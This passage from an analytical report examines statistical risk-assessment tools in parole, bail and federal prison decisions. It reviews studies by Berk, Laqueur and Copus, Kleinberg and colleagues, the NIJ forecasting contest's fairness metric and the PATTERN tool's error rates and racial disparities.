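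The two sets of prisoners were similar in age, race, prior arrests and misconduct in prison. However, 54 per cent of the prisoners with timely forecasts were flagged as serving time for a violent crime, against 34 per cent of the others, partly because staff had given violent cases priority. According to Berk and Fink, many of the interviews with nonviolent offenders were also conducted by different officials, who did not begin to use the forecasts until March 2013. Berk dealt with the imbalance by analysing flagged and unflagged prisoners separately.

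Among 14,283 prisoners at their first parole hearing, the board released 62 per cent when it had no forecast and 58 per cent when it had one. Part of that drop probably comes from the flag. Across all hearings, the board released 52 per cent of people with a violent conviction and 62 per cent of the rest, so a 20-point difference in the share of violent cases would by itself lower the release rate by about two points.

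The table gives release rates for first hearings where the forecast had high reliability.

| Forecast | No violent flag, forecast late | No violent flag, forecast seen | Violent flag, forecast late | Violent flag, forecast seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Other arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |

The one large change is among prisoners without the flag for whom the model confidently predicted violence. A plausible explanation is that members would have learned most from the forecast about dangerous people whose current offence was not violent. The board had long treated a violent conviction as a warning sign, but Berk found that it added little once the model had the rest of the file. Still, this is one of 18 such comparisons, and Berk tested whether release rates differed between the three forecasts, not whether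 each rate changed once members saw the forecast. He concluded that the overall pattern of releases had hardly changed. Even without the forecasts, the board tended to release the people whom the model rated safe, because the board and the model used much the same information.

Berk then looked for changes in individual decisions. He trained a second random forest to predict the board's decisions when it had forecasts, and applied it to prisoners whose forecasts had come late. The model predicted refusal for 17 per cent of those the board had paroled and parole for 48 per cent of those it had refused. At a 62 per cent release rate, its predictions differed from the board's decisions in about 29 per cent of cases. This is close to its ordinary error rate of about 30 per cent, so the differences may not reflect the forecasts. Berk and Fink made a better comparison by training one model on hearings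 with forecasts and another on hearings without them. The two models' predictions differed in about 13 per cent of cases.

### Fewer new arrests

Berk reports that 58 per cent of people paroled at their first hearing were arrested again within two years, and projects that the figure would have been about 27 per cent if the board had released only those forecast to have no new arrest. The comparison measures how well the forecasts separate people by risk, but not how many more people would have stayed in prison. The 58 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the evaluation's main data on later arrests, which show new arrests for only about a third of first-hearing parolees. Berk does not explain the gap.

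To find out whether arrests fell, he used a regression discontinuity, which fits a trend to outcomes on each side of a cut-off and tests for a jump at that point. The cut-off here was the date on which most hearings began to have forecasts. If nothing else changed on that date, the forecasts probably caused any jump. Berk followed 10,381 people released at first hearings from 2011 to 2013 for two years each. The odds of a violent arrest while under supervision, relative to no arrest, fell by 34 per cent at the cut-off, and the odds of any other kind of arrest fell by 19 per cent.

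Odds make these effects look larger than they are. Just before the change, the odds were about 0.05 for a violent arrest and 0.48 for another arrest, which means that about 33 of every 1,000 parolees had a violent arrest and 314 had another kind. Afterwards, about 23 had a violent arrest and 273 had another kind. Total arrests fell by about 14 per cent, well below the roughly 25 per cent implied by Berk's summary that the board achieved about half of a projected 50 per cent reduction.

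Such a fall would still matter a great deal if the forecasts caused it. But the forecasts were phased in over six months, so there was no sharp cut-off, although four different dates gave similar results. The before-and-after variable was also closely correlated with the date itself, which Berk and Fink say inflated the key standard errors almost fourfold. They found convincing effects only for first hearings. Among people returned to prison for breaking parole, the odds of a violent arrest under supervision rose by 66 per cent, although in a group this small the rise could be chance. For all prisoners combined, the odds of a violent arrest fell by 34 per cent and those of any other arrest by 9 per cent, but the fall for violent arrests was only 19 per cent when they included arrests after supervision had ended.

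In the decision data, the board seems to have changed few of its choices, which also makes the fall in arrests harder to explain. Berk, who was evaluating a tool he had built, suggests that the forecasts had more influence once members were used to them, and that discussions about the forecasts may have made members look more carefully at every file. He knew of no other reform at the time but admits that supervision practices were often changing.

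Even a perfect estimate of the fall in arrests would leave out needless detentions, which estimates by Laqueur and Copus (2024) suggest may be common in New York.

### Learning and choosing

Berk put the costs into the training. A designer could instead train a model on unweighted cases to get calibrated probabilities, then apply the cost ratio by moving the threshold. Elkan guessed in 2001 that the choice between these methods would matter little. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that putting the costs into training can do worse than applying them afterwards, even when success is measured by those same costs.

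They explain this by separating two tasks that a loss function governs. One is choosing what to report for a patient with, say, a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia. The other is learning which patterns in the X-ray show whether the chance is 10 per cent or 50 per cent. Weighting one error more heavily than another leads the model to choose correctly but can weaken its incentive to learn those patterns.

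A common loss function charges the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose the designer multiplies that charge by w whenever the patient has pneumonia. If the true probability is q, the model does best to report

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w at 99, the model should report 92 per cent for a patient whose true chance is 10 per cent, and 99 per cent for one whose chance is 50 per cent. Both reports are near the top of the scale, so telling the two patients apart improves the model's score very little. If half the patients are of each kind, and the weights are scaled to the same total as in the unweighted case, the improvement is about a thirteenth of what it would be without weighting. A neural network trains by small steps that reduce its loss, so training pushes it only weakly towards a distinction that hardly affects the loss.

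Autor and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, counting a pneumonia case 99 times as heavily as any other class. They trained one version of a neural network with these weights and another without them, then converted the second version's predictions with the formula above. Over five runs, the converted predictions had a weighted loss on new X-rays that was on average 7 per cent lower than that of the version trained with the weights. The loss was also 1 to 6 per cent lower when they gave the extra weight to any of three other chest conditions. In two collections of small photographs, with a different type of network, the reduction was 27 per cent when cats had the extra weight and 15 per cent when maple trees did.

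The gains in decisions were smaller. A score that weighted correct answers in the same way rose by 6 per cent for pneumonia and 2 per cent for a collapsed lung, but did not change for the other two conditions. For the photographs, it rose by 1 per cent or less. A parole board would care mainly about this second kind of score, because the board either releases a person or does not.

The result may not carry over to Berk's forests. Trees are not trained by gradient descent, and although Autor and colleagues mention them among the methods their framework could cover, they ran no experiments on them. Parole ratios are also much milder than 99 to 1. In the example with 10 and 50 per cent risks, a ratio of 10 to 1 cuts the reward for learning by about half, while 99 to 1 cuts it to a thirteenth. Weights can even help when the event is rare, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge for extreme probabilities.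 With a ratio of 10 to 1, the reward for separating people with a 0.5 per cent risk from people with a 5 per cent risk is about one and a half times what it would be without weights, and most of Philadelphia's clients were in roughly that range.

The Philadelphia study includes a logistic regression, the older standard method, trained without cost weights. It found only one of the 322 people who faced murder charges. The regression appears to have kept the usual threshold of 50 per cent, which almost nobody reaches when the base rate is 1 per cent, so this result may not be strong evidence for building in the ratio. A fair test would lower the threshold until the regression flagged as many people as the forest did, then compare how many of the 322 each found. The same test on a forest grown from ordinary samples would show whether oversampling had made Berk's trees learn less well.

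## New York's release decisions and the price of prison against crime

Two groups of researchers studied release decisions in New York and tried to count needless detentions as well as new arrests. One studied the state's parole board, and the other studied the judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Each group compared the actual decisions with those that would result from releasing people strictly in order of predicted risk. A better order can mean less crime with the same number of people locked up, or fewer people locked up with the same crime. Either result is an improvement regardless of how one weighs prison against crime, but deciding how many people to hold requires weighing the two.

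### A parole board that hardly sorted by risk

In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus examined hearings from 2012 to 2015, when the New York State Parole Board released about 20 per cent of the people it considered. They linked the board's online hearing records to the state's arrest records and trained a model on 4,168 men whom the board had released, using 91 facts about each, such as his age, sentence and past arrests. The model predicted the chance of any arrest within three years, and of an arrest for a violent felony. It combines several methods, including a random forest, and gives most weight to those that did best on cases left out of training.

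Laqueur and Copus applied the model to the men whom the board had refused, ranked everyone by predicted risk, and worked out what would have happened if the board had released the lowest-risk men first. They measured the loss in arrests and releases, not in money. Of the men released in 2015, 33 per cent were arrested again within three years, and 6 per cent were arrested for a violent felony. If the board had released the same number of men but chosen those with the lowest risk, those figures could have been 10 and 2 per cent. Or it could have released 80 per cent of the men without raising either arrest rate. Even if the refused men were twice as risky as the model predicted, the board could have released 49 per cent.

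These arrest rates are shares of the men released, so releasing more men at the same rate means more arrests. Of every 1,000 men, the board released about 200, and 66 of them were arrested again. If it had released 490 at the same rate, about 162 would have been arrested. That is 290 more men at home and 96 more arrested, usually for something other than a violent felony. Some of those arrests would have happened later anyway, since many men who are refused parole go home when their sentences end. Whether three more releases are worth one more arrest depends on how much weight time in prison gets against crime, which the arrest rate doesn't measure.

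The evidence that the board sorted poorly does not depend on how one weighs prison against crime. The men it released and the men it refused had a similar spread of predicted risks. Laqueur and Copus estimate that if the board had released everyone, the three-year arrest rate would have been 35 per cent instead of 31.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

These estimates face the problem of selective labels. Parole commissioners question prisoners and read their letters, so they may have refused some men for good reasons that are not in the data. A model that learned only from the released men would then rate the refused men as safer than they were.

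Laqueur and Copus looked at second hearings for signs that hidden facts had counted heavily against the refused men. If they had, the board should have released fewer of these men the second time than a model of its decisions predicted. It released 24 per cent, against a prediction of 20. A more direct test used 6,784 refused men who later went home at the end of their sentences. The arrest model accurately predicted arrests of any kind but underestimated violent arrests, predicting 9 per cent when the actual figure was 11.7 per cent.

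The last test used data from 2017, when the board had new members and raised its release rate to 31 per cent. In the year after release, 17.6 per cent of the men released had a new arrest, compared with a predicted 15 per cent. If the whole gap came from men whom the earlier board would have refused, those men's risk was about 50 per cent higher than predicted. Doubling the predicted risk of the refused men therefore looks cautious. But the test on completed sentences could not include men serving up to life, because their sentences never end, and these men made up more than a quarter of those paroled.

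Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). Soon after an arrest, a judge releases the defendant, sets bail, or orders jail. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the study's main results count missed court dates as "crime". The judges released 74 per cent of defendants, of whom 15 per cent missed court. They released nearly half of the 1 per cent whom the study's model rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released missed court.

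The judges might have had good reasons to take that chance, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. Cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges in the same borough see similar defendants over time. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 per cent of defendants. The next fifth jailed another 6.6 per cent of all defendants and had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates.

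The researchers then took the people whom the most lenient judges had released and, on paper, jailed the riskiest of them until the total jailed matched the stricter judges' total. Missed court dates fell by 20.1 per cent. The model could also match the stricter judges' result by jailing only 2.8 per cent more defendants. This method requires no guesses about unseen outcomes, because everyone in the starting group had been released and a person in jail cannot miss court. It assumes that the lenient judges were no better than the others at using information missing from the data. To check this, the researchers trained a model only on the lenient judges' releases, and it predicted the outcomes of the stricter judges' releases about equally well.

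This comparison covers only the effect of jailing more people. Laqueur and Copus could not use it, because their data do not name the commissioners. To estimate the effect of also releasing people, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that each jailed defendant would have missed court as often as similar defendants whom judges released. On that assumption, missed court dates could fall by 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could fall by 42 per cent with no more missed dates. These rates cover all defendants, jailed or not, so here a constant rate does mean a constant number.

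The 25 per cent figure is safer, because most of that gain comes from jailing high-risk people whose outcomes are on record. When the researchers assumed, as a worst case, that everyone whom even the lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court, they reported that the gains shrank to 14 and 19 per cent. Calculating from the rates in the same table gives smaller gains, about 7 and 11 per cent, but the model still does better than the judges. A similar analysis of felony cases in 40 large urban counties found that crime could fall by 19 per cent or jailing by 25 per cent, with crime measured by new arrests as well as missed court dates.

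### Aims that the model leaves out

Suppose a woman may well miss court, but a judge releases her because jail would leave her children with nobody to look after them. A comparison of judges and models based only on missed court dates counts her release as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted-payoff bias. A model can beat a judge on the outcome it predicts but do worse on others the judge cares about.

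Releasing people in order of their predicted risk of missing court, while keeping the same number in jail, would also reduce new arrests by 11 per cent, arrests for violent crime by 15 per cent, and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13 per cent. The choice of which outcome to predict still matters a great deal, because a model trained to predict murder, rape and robbery would reduce arrests for those crimes by 57 per cent but missed court dates by only 3 per cent.

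The model did not use race, but 90 per cent of the people it jailed would be Black or Hispanic, compared with 89 per cent of those the judges jailed. When the researchers capped the jailed share of each group at the judges' level, missed court dates would still fall by almost as much. Jailing each group in proportion to its share of defendants would lower the Black and Hispanic share of those jailed to 82 per cent, and missed court dates would still fall by 23 per cent.

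The data did not include jobs or family circumstances. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave eight of 16 judges guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines, which the researchers take as indirect evidence that they had not already been deciding as well as they could. This evidence is weak, since judges might also follow official guidelines out of deference.

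Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, gave the judges more benefit of the doubt. They tested whether each judge's decisions could be justified, given accurate predictions, by any private information and any weighting of the harm of jailing someone against the harm of a missed court date. The weighting could vary with a defendant's race and with either age or whether the charge was a felony. They used differences between strict and lenient judges to set an upper limit on how often jailed defendants would have missed court if released. A judge fails the test by, for example, releasing a group that misses court more often than the upper limit for a similar group the judge jails.

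At least 20 per cent of the 25 busiest judges failed the stricter test, mostly because they treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Kleinberg and colleagues had found that their model beat all 25, but the stricter test leaves open the possibility that many of these judges had aims or information of their own. Its result also depends on which characteristics are allowed to affect the costs. If a judge spares people with difficult family lives out of mercy, and those people miss court more often, the test can count this as a bad prediction.

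Omitted aims are a much bigger problem for parole. New York's parole law requires the board to consider whether a release would "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law". Among the men the board released, about 1 per cent of those convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent crime, compared with almost 12 per cent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. Yet the board released the two groups at about the same rate. Laqueur and Copus cannot tell whether the board misjudged the risks, wanted to punish murder for longer, or feared the public reaction to a murderer's release. They describe their estimate as a measure of the losses caused by the law as well as of how well the board decides. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because its legal aims are so narrow, and they warn that predicting reoffending better than a judge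 does would not show that the judge's sentences could be improved.

### A price for a jail stay

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) report that jailing one person costs New York City about $1,500 a day. An average stay on Rikers Island, the city's main jail complex, lasts 115 days and so costs $172,500. Detaining one person fewer saves much less than that, because the city still pays for the guards and buildings. The researchers put the saving at 20 per cent of the average cost, or $34,500, using an estimate from the Vera Institute, a research organisation.

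The estimated cost of detention also includes $3,200 for the detained person, of which about $1,000 is for lost earnings and $2,200 is for the loss of freedom. The $2,200 comes from an estimate of what defendants would pay to avoid jail, and works out to $19 a day. People with little money cannot offer much for their freedom, so this method almost guarantees a low figure.

Together, these make K, the cost of holding someone, $37,700. When the full cost of detention is counted, the threshold is K/H, where H is here the harm of a missed court date. Ludwig and colleagues do not put a dollar value on that harm, because they compare policies with the same number of missed court dates and crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues roughly estimate that the stricter groups of judges jailed people above a predicted risk of between 31 and 40 per cent. At $37,700 a stay, those judges' decisions imply that a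 missed court date does between $95,000 and $123,000 of harm.

That is a lot for a missed hearing. Some judges may have been thinking of other crimes, which they were legally required to ignore, or may not have counted the full cost of jail. The cost figures are also about a decade newer than the decisions. For illustration, the table uses three values of H: $50,000, $100,000 (near the lower end of that range) and $200,000. It applies the resulting thresholds to the defendants whom judges released, using rates of missed court dates derived from those Kleinberg and colleagues report for the riskiest 1, 5, 10 and 25 per cent.

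| Released defendants, by predicted risk | Share who missed court | Hold if H is $50,000 (threshold 75%)? | Hold if H is $100,000 (threshold 38%)? | Hold if H is $200,000 (threshold 19%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 56% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Next 4% | 43% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Next 5% | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| Next 15% | 25% | No | No | Yes |
| Remaining 75% | 10% | No | No | No |

If the harm is valued at $100,000, the judges should have jailed another 5 per cent of the people they released. That share falls to zero if the harm is valued at $50,000 and rises to 25 per cent at $200,000.

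The cost of jail matters at least as much as the harm. In 2017 Kleinberg and colleagues put the cost of jailing someone in the United States at about $30,000 a year and the average stay in New York City at about two months, or roughly $5,000 a stay. With that figure and the same $3,200 for the detained person, the threshold at $100,000 of harm falls to 8 per cent, and even the lowest-risk group in the table is above it on average. With the full $172,500, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so no risk would justify jail. The lower, marginal figure suits a judge deciding one case, because that decision will not change the number of guards. A city planning to close a jail building should use something nearer the average.

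### The tool in New York's courtrooms

New York City began using a new risk tool for release decisions in November 2019. A research centre run by Ludwig helped build the tool, which Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) describe in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*. City officials avoided having to weigh missed court dates against detentions by setting the threshold to recommend release for as many people as they could without expecting more missed dates. They therefore used the whole gain from better prediction to reduce detentions.

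The previous tool, from 2003, recommended release for 32 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9 and 83.5 per cent respectively. The judges, who make the final decision, still released white defendants at a rate about three percentage points higher.

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that risk tools are fragile, because a few poor choices by builders or buyers can make them useless or harmful. Builders often ignore aims that the label does not capture, and test their tools without accounting for selective labels. Public agencies often buy tools from companies that know far more about the tools than the agencies do. American regulators require trials of a new medicine before doctors can prescribe it, but nobody requires comparable tests of a risk tool.

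Judges also have to know when to overrule the tool. A tool can draw on far more past cases than any judge, but a judge sees things in the courtroom that no database records. Kleinberg and colleagues found that this extra information, or whatever else influenced the judges, seems to have made their decisions less accurate on average. They trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts alone, then simulated jailing defendants in the order the model expected judges to jail them. The simulation achieved the same reduction in missed court dates as the second most lenient group of judges by jailing 4.7 per cent more defendants, compared with 6.6 per cent more for the judges themselves.

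A prediction tool has no effect if judges ignore it. Ludwig and colleagues cite research on Kentucky, where judges at first followed a tool and then gradually returned to their old habits, and on Virginia, where another tool made no detectable difference to crime or jailing.

Their estimate of the New York tool's value uses a measure called the marginal value of public funds. It divides the benefit to the people affected by the net cost to the government:

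value = W / (E − C),

where W is the benefit, E the cost of the programme and C the public money it saves. The bail study suggested that detentions could fall by about 40 per cent. Ludwig and colleagues assume that judges using the tool achieve a quarter of that, or 1,000 fewer detentions out of 10,000 a year. This saves the city $34.5 million and is worth $3.2 million to the people who stay out of jail. News reports put the cost of building the tool at $2.7 million, which they round up to $4 million. Because the savings exceed the cost, they call the value infinite, which means that the tool pays for itself and benefits people as well.

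The result holds even if the estimated cost of jail is far off. With 1,000 fewer detentions, the tool breaks even if each one saves the city $4,000, or about 2 per cent of the average cost of a stay. The result depends much more on how judges respond to the tool, because the 1,000 is an assumption. At $34,500 a stay, the tool must prevent about 116 detentions to cover its cost. It may well do so, given how many more releases the new tool recommends, but its recommendations don't show what judges would have decided without it.

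In early 2024 every courtroom in the city was still using the tool, and the formal evaluation of its effects was unfinished. The savings estimate also relies on decisions made before New York restricted the use of bail in 2019. Rambachan and Ludwig warn that judges may not make the same mistakes in the cases where they can still set bail.

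## Two US attempts to write fairness into a recidivism score

A model that makes few errors overall can still make most of its false alarms about one racial group. Neither a Brier score nor a cost ratio prevents this, because both count an error the same way whatever the person's race. The New York bail researchers checked for racial differences only after they had built their model. The National Institute of Justice made fairness part of what entrants had to maximise in its 2021 forecasting contest. Researchers who advise the institute have since proposed something similar for a score that affects how soon many federal prisoners go home.

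### A prize for equal false alarms

Entrants to the contest forecast who would reoffend among people whom Georgia had released to parole supervision between 2013 and 2015. They trained their models on data on 18,028 people, 10,313 of them Black and 7,715 white. Within a year of release, 5,377 of these people had reoffended, a base rate of 29.8 per cent. Entrants then made forecasts for another 7,807 people, whose outcomes only the organisers knew.

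Most prizes went to the lowest Brier scores. The fairness prizes went to the highest values of

(1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FP_Black − FP_white|),

where FP is the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model had given a chance of 50 per cent or more. A perfect forecast would score 1.

An entrant can make the second factor exactly 1 by capping every forecast at 0.4999. The model then predicts that nobody will reoffend, so both false positive rates are zero and there is no gap between them.

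The cap reduces accuracy very little. If someone has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and a forecast of 0.5 has one of 0.25, so the cap worsens that person's expected score by 0.01. With a base rate of about 30 per cent, few people have a risk above 50 per cent. If one person in ten is at 60 per cent and everyone else is below the cut-off, capping worsens the overall Brier score by only 0.001. A gap of two percentage points between the false positive rates lowers the fairness score by about 0.016, so removing the gap raises that score by about 16 times as much as the cap lowers it.

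Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, trained several models on half of the 18,028 cases and tested them on the other half. The table gives some of their results. Its last row applies the contest's formula to a forecast that gives everyone the same 29.8 per cent chance.

| Forecast | Brier score | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | Fairness score |
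|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.192 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 0.787 |
| Linear regression | 0.192 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.793 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty in training | 0.193 | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.794 |
| Linear regression, high forecasts lowered for Black people only | 0.192 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.804 |
| Linear regression, all forecasts capped at 0.4999 | 0.192 | 0% | 0% | 0.808 |
| The same 29.8% for everyone | 0.209 | 0% | 0% | 0.791 |

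The models' fairness scores ran from 0.787 to 0.808. Their Brier scores hardly differed, so nearly all the variation came from the gap in false positives. The crude cap scored at least as high as every subtler method, and even a forecast that gives everyone the same probability scored higher than the logistic regression.

Mohler and Porter also entered the contest, which had one round for each of the three years after release. They capped the women's forecasts in every round and the men's in the last (Porter and Mohler 2022, *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*). They placed first, third and second in the fairness category for women but never reached the top five for men. Capping probably reduces accuracy less for women, because only 22 per cent of them reoffended in the first year, against 31 per cent of men, so fewer of their forecasts come near the cut-off. If all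 entrants cap their forecasts, the fairness prize goes to the one with the lowest Brier score, and the contest already had separate prizes for that.

Another team, Gio Circo and Andrew Wheeler, capped its forecasts. Wheeler writes in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* that he first tried building the fairness rule into the model's training, but this only added noise. In the first two rounds, the team did much better on the fairness prizes than on accuracy, though it also won an overall prize in the second. Each team had to enter the same forecasts for both kinds of prize, and Wheeler is fairly sure the cap kept his team from winning an accuracy prize in the first round.

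A parole office might use such forecasts to decide who gets drug treatment or help finding work. If the forecast is that nobody will reoffend, the office can't use it to choose anyone, and Mohler and Porter call this solution useless in practice. When people with high forecasts get help, the more harmful error is to miss someone who needed it, and the capped forecasts miss everyone who reoffends. Their false negative rate is 100 per cent in both racial groups, so a prize for equal false negative rates would also have rewarded them.

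The office could choose a lower threshold, since the capped forecasts still rank most people by risk. At 30 per cent, however, a capped model flags the same people as an uncapped one, with the same racial gap in false alarms. The contest's cut-off of 50 per cent treats a missed reoffender and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas Philadelphia's probation officials had suggested treating a missed reoffender as ten times worse. The cap therefore removed the gap only at a threshold that few officials would use.

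Wheeler suggests replacing the formula with the Brier score plus λ times the gap in false positives, with λ set by how much accuracy the designer will give up for fairness. That makes the trade-off explicit but does not stop the capping. The contest's formula is already roughly 1 minus the Brier score minus 0.8 times the gap, and in the example above capping would still improve the score at any λ over 0.05. Moving the cut-off to 30 per cent does not stop it either. The forecast of 29.8 per cent for everyone would still score 0.791, and a model with a Brier score of 0.192 would beat it only if its gap were less than about two percentage points. A rule that every entry must flag the same number of people would work better, because nobody could then close the gap by flagging no one.

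### A score that shortens time in prison

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to rate every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. The department's tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), has two scales for men and two for women. One predicts "general" recidivism, meaning any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, apart from minor traffic offences. The other predicts an arrest for a violent act. Each scale adds up points and sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk, and a prisoner's overall level is the higher of the two results.

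On the general scale for men, 40 points or more means medium or high risk. A 35-year-old with a fairly long criminal record gets 21 points for his age and 24 for his record, for a total of 45. If nothing else affects his score, completing two prison courses takes off 6 points and moves him to low risk. Turning 41 would also move him to low risk, because it takes off 7 points.

The risk level affects how quickly prisoners earn credits that move them sooner to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement. The law excludes people convicted of certain offences. Everyone else can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of taking part in programmes, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments. Medium- and high-risk prisoners must also petition the warden before their credits count.

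GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the Bureau of Prisons does not tie these credits to participation. A prisoner earns them by staying eligible and not refusing recommended programmes, even if no place is available. The risk score does depend on completing courses, but only 10 of the bureau's 48 approved programmes for reducing recidivism lower it.

The department built PATTERN in a hurry because Congress had allowed it 210 days, some of which were lost to a government shutdown. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes several mistakes that outside consultants found when they checked the work in 2020. The developers had counted joining a programme as completing it. They had also treated each day of work in the prison factories as a separate work programme, and had given people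 who finished both residential and non-residential drug treatment credit only for the non-residential treatment. Because a regression estimates all its weights together, such errors can also distort the weights of items that were coded correctly. Correcting the errors changed 37 of 60 weights.

The corrected version put 10.9 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women at a different risk level. Of the men, 5,130 moved across the line between low and medium risk that governs the credits. The faulty version had rated 2,793 of them too high and 2,337 too low. WXXI News' *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early* (January 2022) reported that about 14,000 people were in the wrong category. The bureau has used the corrected version, PATTERN 1.3, since May 2022.

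Correcting the code did not remove the racial differences. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) applied the corrected tool to 40,293 people who had left federal prison in the year to September 2019. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The general scale for men had an AUC of 0.775, which is high for this kind of tool.

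But among men with the same score on the general scale, Black men were on average 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to be rearrested or returned to custody, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. The table compares Black and white men on the general scale, counting a medium or high risk rating as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
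| Reoffended within three years | 50% | 43% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 38% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 66% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 41% | 19% |
| False negative rate | 23% | 37% |

Among men who stayed out of trouble, Black men were more than twice as likely as white men to have a rating that would have limited their credits. Aamra Ahmad of the American Civil Liberties Union told reporters that no technical fix could make such tools safe and fair. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor who studies risk assessment, thought PATTERN might be worth saving, because the alternative is the judgement of people who have their own biases.

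### Why two tests of fairness conflict

A similar dispute had already arisen over COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that meets the company's standard cannot also have equal error rates for both. In the Florida data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

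The proof takes only a few steps. Let p be a group's base rate and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − v)/v people who do not reoffend. Dividing these false alarms by the (1 − p)N people who stay out of trouble gives the false positive rate:

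FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same v and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. So when base rates differ, a designer who insists on equal v can equalise one error rate but not both.

By this formula, base rates account for 6 of the 22 points between PATTERN's false positive rates for white men (19 per cent) and Black men (41 per cent). If Black men had the same v and false negative rate as white men, their false positive rate would be 25 per cent, because more of them reoffended. The other 16 points arise because the tool flags a larger share of Black reoffenders and its flags are less accurate for Black men. Keeping v equal and lowering the false positive rate for Black men to 19 per cent would mean missing 52 per cent of the Black men who reoffend, compared with 37 per cent of the white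 men.

Chouldechova's theorem concerns people on one side of a cut-off. Calibration requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. A calibrated score can still have different values of v, because the people above the cut-off may score further above it in one group than in the other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a calibrated score cannot give reoffenders the same average score in both groups and also give non-reoffenders the same average score in both groups, except in special cases such as equal base rates or perfect prediction. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the data are close to one of those cases.

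### A penalty for unequal calibration

Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, the consultants who found the errors in PATTERN, later worked with the statistician Greg Ridgeway on a way to build calibration into the training. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, choose the weights of a logistic regression to minimise

prediction loss + λ × F.

The prediction loss is the usual logarithmic one. F measures how much a person's race still reveals about the chance of rearrest once the score is known. Calculating F means fitting a flexible curve relating the score to rearrests, then letting the curve differ by race and testing how much the fit improves. If the two curves coincide, F is close to zero. A larger λ puts more weight on bringing the curves together during training. Race affects the score only through this penalty and is not an item in it, which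 matters because the department has warned that scoring people by race could raise legal problems.

Without further constraints, such training can reach equal calibration in perverse ways. Because criminal records differ between racial groups, the model can bring the curves together by changing how it scores a record, and it may end up treating a more serious record as a sign of lower risk. Hester and colleagues therefore add two constraints. A worse criminal record can never lower the score, and taking part in rehabilitation programmes can never raise it. Prisoners know what affects their scores, so they would be discouraged from taking courses if completing them raised their scores.

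The overall AUC falls from 0.78 for PATTERN to 0.77 for the new model. For every 100 pairs of one person who was rearrested and one who was not, the new model ranks about one more pair in the wrong order. The AUC falls by 0.01 for white and Black people and by 0.02 for Hispanic people, and does not change for Native American and Asian people. These losses are small, but the AUC averages over every possible cut-off, whereas the credits depend mainly on the line between low and medium risk. A fairer comparison for prisoners would count how many people move across that line and how many of them reoffend.

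Hester and colleagues warn that forcing calibration to be perfect would leave the model predicting the overall rearrest rate for everyone. By their own definition, that model would still not be calibrated when base rates differ. If every man in the 2019 group had a score of 47 per cent, 50 per cent of the Black men and 43 per cent of the white men would reoffend. Giving everyone the same score would, however, earn full marks for equal false positive rates, as it does in the Georgia contest.

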